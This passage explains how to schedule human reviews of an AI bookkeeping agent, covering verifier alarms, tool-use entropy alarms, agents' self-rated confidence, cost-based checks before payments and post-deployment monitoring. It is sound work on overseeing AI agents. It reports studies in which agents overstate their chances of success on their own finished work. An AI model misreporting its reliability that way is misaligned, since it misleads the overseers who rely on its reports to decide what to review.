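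For invoices, an interval of 12 has the lowest cost. Every interval in the table from 8 to 20 is within 6% of that cost, so a larger test would hardly change the decision. For transfers, 14 has the lowest cost. An interval of 16 costs slightly more and 18 costs far more, while 12 costs only 3% more. The accountant chooses 12 because the sharp rise in cost might start a step or two earlier in another sample of ledgers.

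The company also wants to know how long the intervals could be if at least 90% of them had to be correct in each domain, with 95% joint confidence. This allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing an interval, split equally so that each domain gets 2.5%. With 120 runs, an interval passes if no more than 5 runs contain an error, because a true reliability of 90% would produce so few only 1.6% of the time.

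The tester then tries the intervals in order. On invoices, 2 runs contain an error after one step, 4 after two and 7 after three, so she stops at three and the longest approved interval is 2. On transfers, 4 runs contain an error after 14 steps and 7 after 15, so the longest approved interval is 14. The accountant's choice of 12 for transfers meets the 90% target with some margin. Her choice of 12 for invoices takes the fewest steps per finished invoice, but only 79% of groups are correct, well short of that target. If invoices had to meet it as well, she would have to review them every 2 entries, which would take about 3.1 steps per finished invoice.

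## What should override a fixed interval?

An interval of 12 invoices reflects the agent's average record. The accountant would keep to it even if the agent had spent its last five steps failing to open the bank file, or if the next step was a payment to a supplier rather than a line in a draft ledger. Even the more flexible schedules that Zhou and colleagues calculate are fixed before the run begins. An earlier review can be worthwhile if the current run shows signs of trouble, or if a mistake in the next action would be expensive.

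### Turning a verifier's scores into an alarm

A verifier is a model that scores each step of an agent's work, usually by estimating how likely the run is to succeed. Stopping the agent the first time the score falls below a set level can interrupt good work, especially in a long run, where the score has many chances to dip.

Stopping low-scoring runs can stop many successful ones, even when the scores are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the rest have a 50% chance, and each run's score equals its chance of success. Out of 100,000 runs, about 495 low-scoring ones and 500 high-scoring ones succeed, so a rule that stops every run with a score below 1% would stop about half of the successful runs.

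Their method starts from a set of finished runs, each with the verifier's scores and a label for the final result. On half of these runs, it fits a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance g that a run will succeed given all its scores so far. It then calculates

M = ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)),

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. M is an estimate of how many times more likely these scores are in a failed run than in a successful one, much like the ratio in Wald's test.

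The other half of the data sets the alarm level. The method records the highest M in each successful run, then picks a level that few of these runs exceeded. Because it uses the highest value in each run, the limit on false alarms holds even if someone checks M after every step. The user chooses what share of successful runs may raise an alarm, and how much risk to accept that the calibration runs were unrepresentative by chance. With both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, the same number as the test with no failures. With exactly 59, the alarm level is the highest M that any of them reached.

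Suppose 80% of the invoice agent's groups of 12 are correct, so π/(1 − π) is 4. Suppose also that the highest M among 59 correct groups was 14. The scores below are invented.

| Invoice | Verifier's score | Estimated chance that the group will be correct | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 85% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 70% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 30% | 9.3 |
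| 6 | 0.35 | 20% | 16.0 |

M passes 14 at the sixth invoice, so the agent hands control back six invoices before the scheduled review.

### False alarms and missed failures

The guarantee applies to successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. It doesn't limit how many failing runs the rule can miss, so even a rule that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Suppose the alarm goes off in 5% of correct groups and 40% of faulty ones. Out of 100 groups, 80 are correct and 20 are faulty, so the alarm stops 4 correct groups and 8 faulty ones. Of the 88 groups without an alarm, 12 are faulty, or about 14%. The accountant therefore still needs the scheduled review.

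If missed errors matter more to her, she can swap the two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. The test then clears groups that look safe, and wrongly clears at most 5% of the faulty ones. Setting that 5% limit takes at least 59 faulty groups, or about 300 groups in total if one in five is faulty.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths problems and factual questions. The next table shows their results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

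| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated alarm level | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Of the two rules that kept to the limit, E-valuator caught far more failures, but it still missed 22% of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, abandoning the runs it flagged cut token use to 84% of the original total and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Handing control back would do less damage, because after a false alarm the accountant would do an unnecessary review but wouldn't lose a finished ledger.

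The verifiers were weak. Their AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a better score than a failed one, was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, when the verifier may be detecting a hard problem more than a mistake.

### Erratic tool use

Khanal and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no verifier. It measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls were by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of the five calls. The entropy is zero if all five calls used the same tool and 2.32 bits if each used a different one. The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

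With five calls, exceeding 1.711 bits means using at least four different tools. An invoice agent would set off the alarm during normal work if it opened five files in a row, then searched the bank records, wrote a match, ran a check and opened another file. Khanal and colleagues describe repetition as a sign of meltdown, but an agent that ran the same failing search fifty times would never set off the alarm, because their formula gives such repetition an entropy of zero.

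The results fit this reading. On the longest tasks, the alarm went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, at a median of step 17, and in 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, at a median of step 24. Both were among the three most successful models on those tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded on only 8% of those tasks, set off no alarms. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Weaker models may also just use fewer tools.

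They set the threshold from 1,590 runs on short tasks. They left a comparison with hand-labelled meltdowns to later work, so they report no figures for how often the alarm is right. They advise responding to an alarm by starting a fresh context from the last verified state instead of abandoning the task, but they haven't tested this either.

A cruder rule in their test software is easier to justify. It ended any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. It would miss a loop in which the arguments change slightly, but an agent that repeats itself exactly is probably stuck, so handing back control at that point wastes little.

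### Can the agent's own confidence trigger a handback?

The accountant could ask the agent how confident it is and take control back when its confidence drops. This works only if the agent reports lower confidence in runs that are going wrong. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always reports 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use its reports to decide which runs to review first.

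Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Halfway through, the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated successful runs from failed ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. A rule that stopped the agent when confidence fell below 50% would have interrupted many successful Claude runs as well as failed ones.

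The models were too confident about finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates but more than doubled the price. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally for correct and incorrect patches, so they were no better for deciding which patches a person should review first. The other two models' estimates fell more for incorrect patches, though that difference could be due to chance.

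*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the middle of runs. It tested five openly available models on research questions that often took 20 or 30 steps. The agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but no signal tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. Low confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the final answer if the agent is about to drop that line. In one run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% while the agent looked for a headmaster who had become an ambassador, then rose to 95% once a better combination of clues led to the right man.

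Matching invoices involves less of this, since the agent finishes one match before it starts the next. If the agent rated its confidence after finishing each group of 12, those ratings might behave more like the final ratings in the research tasks. That is a guess, and the accountant would need to compare the ratings with her own reviews before relying on them.

Training can improve the ratings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual result, which cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such an agent could help the accountant choose a shorter interval for a hard ledger, but she could not count on it to notice when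 its work on an ordinary ledger was going wrong.

Asking agents for their confidence may also reduce task success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the agents had to report their uncertainty in more detail. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks in the paper.

### When the next action is costly

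A review before a particular action is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review. That expected loss is the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices the error, times the loss if the wrong action goes ahead.

Suppose the agent has a 2% risk of error on each of the two actions below. A review takes two minutes of the accountant's time, worth $2, and she catches 80% of errors. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the company expects to recover half of it.

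| Next action | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from a review | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a match in a draft ledger | $15 | $0.24 | $2 |
| Send a payment of $20,000 | $10,000 | $160 | $2 |

The agent should stop for review before the payment but not before the ledger entry, even though it is equally reliable at both. A review is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds $125.

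The risk is higher if the payment depends on work nobody has reviewed. If the payment is right only when nine earlier matches and the payment step are all right, the chance of an error is about 18%, not 2%. The accountant then has to review the nine matches as well as the payment form.

A full calculation also includes the reviewer's mistakes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives an example from an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Using GPT-4 as a check is therefore worthwhile only if stopping seven bad plans outweighs running 100 checks and losing one good plan.

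For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independent mechanism that acts on the model's output. In the accountant's case, the payment software could refuse any transfer she hasn't approved, so stopping would not depend on the agent recognising that it should stop.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on stored information. In one example, an agent has an address it saved 60 days ago. Using it unchecked is reasonable for a parcel of routine documents but not for a valuable item, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date. The paper shows that as the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to not acting.

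Suppose our agent is about to pay a supplier using last year's bank details, which have a 10% chance of being out of date. An automatic lookup costs $2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Not paying today incurs a $50 late fee. The formula then gives these choices.

| Loss if the details are wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $120 | Pay without the lookup |
| About $120 to $3,900 | Do the lookup, and pay only if it confirms the details |
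| Above $3,900 | Don't pay, and skip the lookup |

If the loss is below $100, the lookup cannot change the decision. Even if it contradicts the stored details, they still have a 50% chance of being right, so the expected loss from paying is less than the late fee. If the loss is above $4,100, the agent should hold the payment even after a confirmation, because the remaining 1.2% chance of error makes the expected loss more than $50. Just inside those limits, the lookup could change the decision but saves less than it costs. A perfectly reliable check, perhaps a phone call to the supplier, would be worthwhile for any large loss if it cost less than $45.

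A handback can be pointless if it comes too late. If an accountant has to send a payment today whatever she finds, reviewing it first only takes up her time. The review has to come early enough for her to hold or correct the payment.

Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle and tested it in simulated environments. When they changed only the size of the loss, the system ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. In the main test, it spent 34% less on checks than a static policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. However, the agent took an approved action in only 44% of cases. In a second environment, the system spent 21% less on checks, but harmful actions got through in about 8% of cases and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. The checks were simulated lookups, and the researchers specified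 which consequences counted as losses, so the results don't show how well the rule would work with human reviewers and real payments.

### Updating the interval after deployment

Each review after deployment gives new evidence about the agent's risk of error. Suppose the agent made 10 first errors in 500 test invoices and then 10 more in the first 250 invoices of real work, again counting each group only up to its first error. The simplest Bayesian update starts from the test results and adds the new counts, which gives 20 errors in 750 invoices, or 2.7%.

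This gives an old test invoice the same weight as a recent real one. Samani and Atkeson recommend giving older outcomes less weight if reliability may have changed without a known cause. If the test results count for half, the estimate becomes 15 in 500, or 3%. With either weighting, the best interval falls from 12 to 10. The accountant should also allow for the errors she misses. If she catches 80% of them, her records will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

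A control chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, helps separate a real change from chance. At an interval of 12 and a 2% risk, about 22 of every 100 groups contain an error. If the accountant reviews 100 groups a month, a chart with the usual limits of three standard deviations would signal a change at 34 or more faulty groups, or at 9 or fewer. A very low count is also a reason to investigate, because she may have stopped looking carefully.

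Such a chart is slow to reveal small changes. If the risk rose to 3%, about 31 groups a month would contain an error, and the chart would signal in only about one month in four. A cumulative chart would detect the rise faster, after roughly 150 groups on average, with a false alarm once every few thousand groups. For these two levels of risk, it adds 0.35 to a running score for each faulty group, subtracts 0.12 for each correct one, never lets the score fall below zero, and signals when the score reaches 4. This is Wald's test, restarted whenever the evidence favours the old risk.

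The accountant shouldn't wait for a chart when she knows something has changed. According to Samani and Atkeson, an estimate holds only for the model, equipment and kinds of input that produced it. After switching to a new model or set of tools, she should return to a short interval and repeat the tests. She should also do new calibration runs for any alarm based on verifier scores, because the new agent's work may score differently even when it is just as good. It helps to change one thing at a time. Samani and Atkeson describe a team that moved its AI-controlled 3D printing to another printer and also had to give the agents different documentation, so it was hard to isolate the effect of the new printer.

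A change in the mix of tasks can raise the average risk without making the agent worse at anything. If the risk is 1% on domestic invoices and 4% on foreign ones, the average is 2% when a third of the invoices are foreign and 2.5% when half are. With separate records for the two kinds, the accountant could see that neither risk had changed and give each kind its own interval.

### What the interval hides

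An agent that always stops for review after 12 invoices produces no evidence about how it would do on a 20th invoice in a row. After a year of real work at that interval, the transfers agent in the earlier example would have an excellent record. The company might take that as a reason to raise the interval to 20, where the agent gets only 16% of groups right.

The entries after each review don't fill this gap if the review changes the agent's situation. The accountant may have started a new session, corrected a balance or confirmed that the work so far was right. An agent working through 20 entries alone would have none of that help.

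Samani and Atkeson note that a system gets outcome data only for the work it uses or checks, so if it stops checking plans because they have been good, it won't detect when they get worse. They recommend continuing to check a random sample and weighting each result by the inverse of its probability of being checked. Suppose the accountant reviews all 40 large payments in a month and finds 2 errors, then reviews a random 50 of the 1,000 small ones and finds 1. Each small payment she checked represents 20, so the estimate is 22 errors in 1,040 payments, or 2.1%. Without the weighting, 3 errors in 90 reviews would give 3.3%.

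Alarms hide outcomes too, because stopping a run hides how it would have ended. In the earlier example, the alarm stopped 8 of 20 faulty groups and 4 of 80 correct ones. Of the groups it left alone, 86% were correct, although the agent's true rate was 80%. The Kaplan–Meier method can't fully correct this, because the alarm is meant to stop the runs most likely to fail.

Evidence about longer intervals has to come from a setting where mistakes do no harm. The company could regularly give the agent copies of recent ledgers, with payments disabled, and let it work through 24 entries with no reviews or alarms. Before raising k from 12 to 16, the company would need labelled runs of at least 16 entries and some longer ones, as in the tests before deployment. The copies should include the difficulties of real work, such as late bank data and missing invoices, or the longer interval may be safe only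 in the test.
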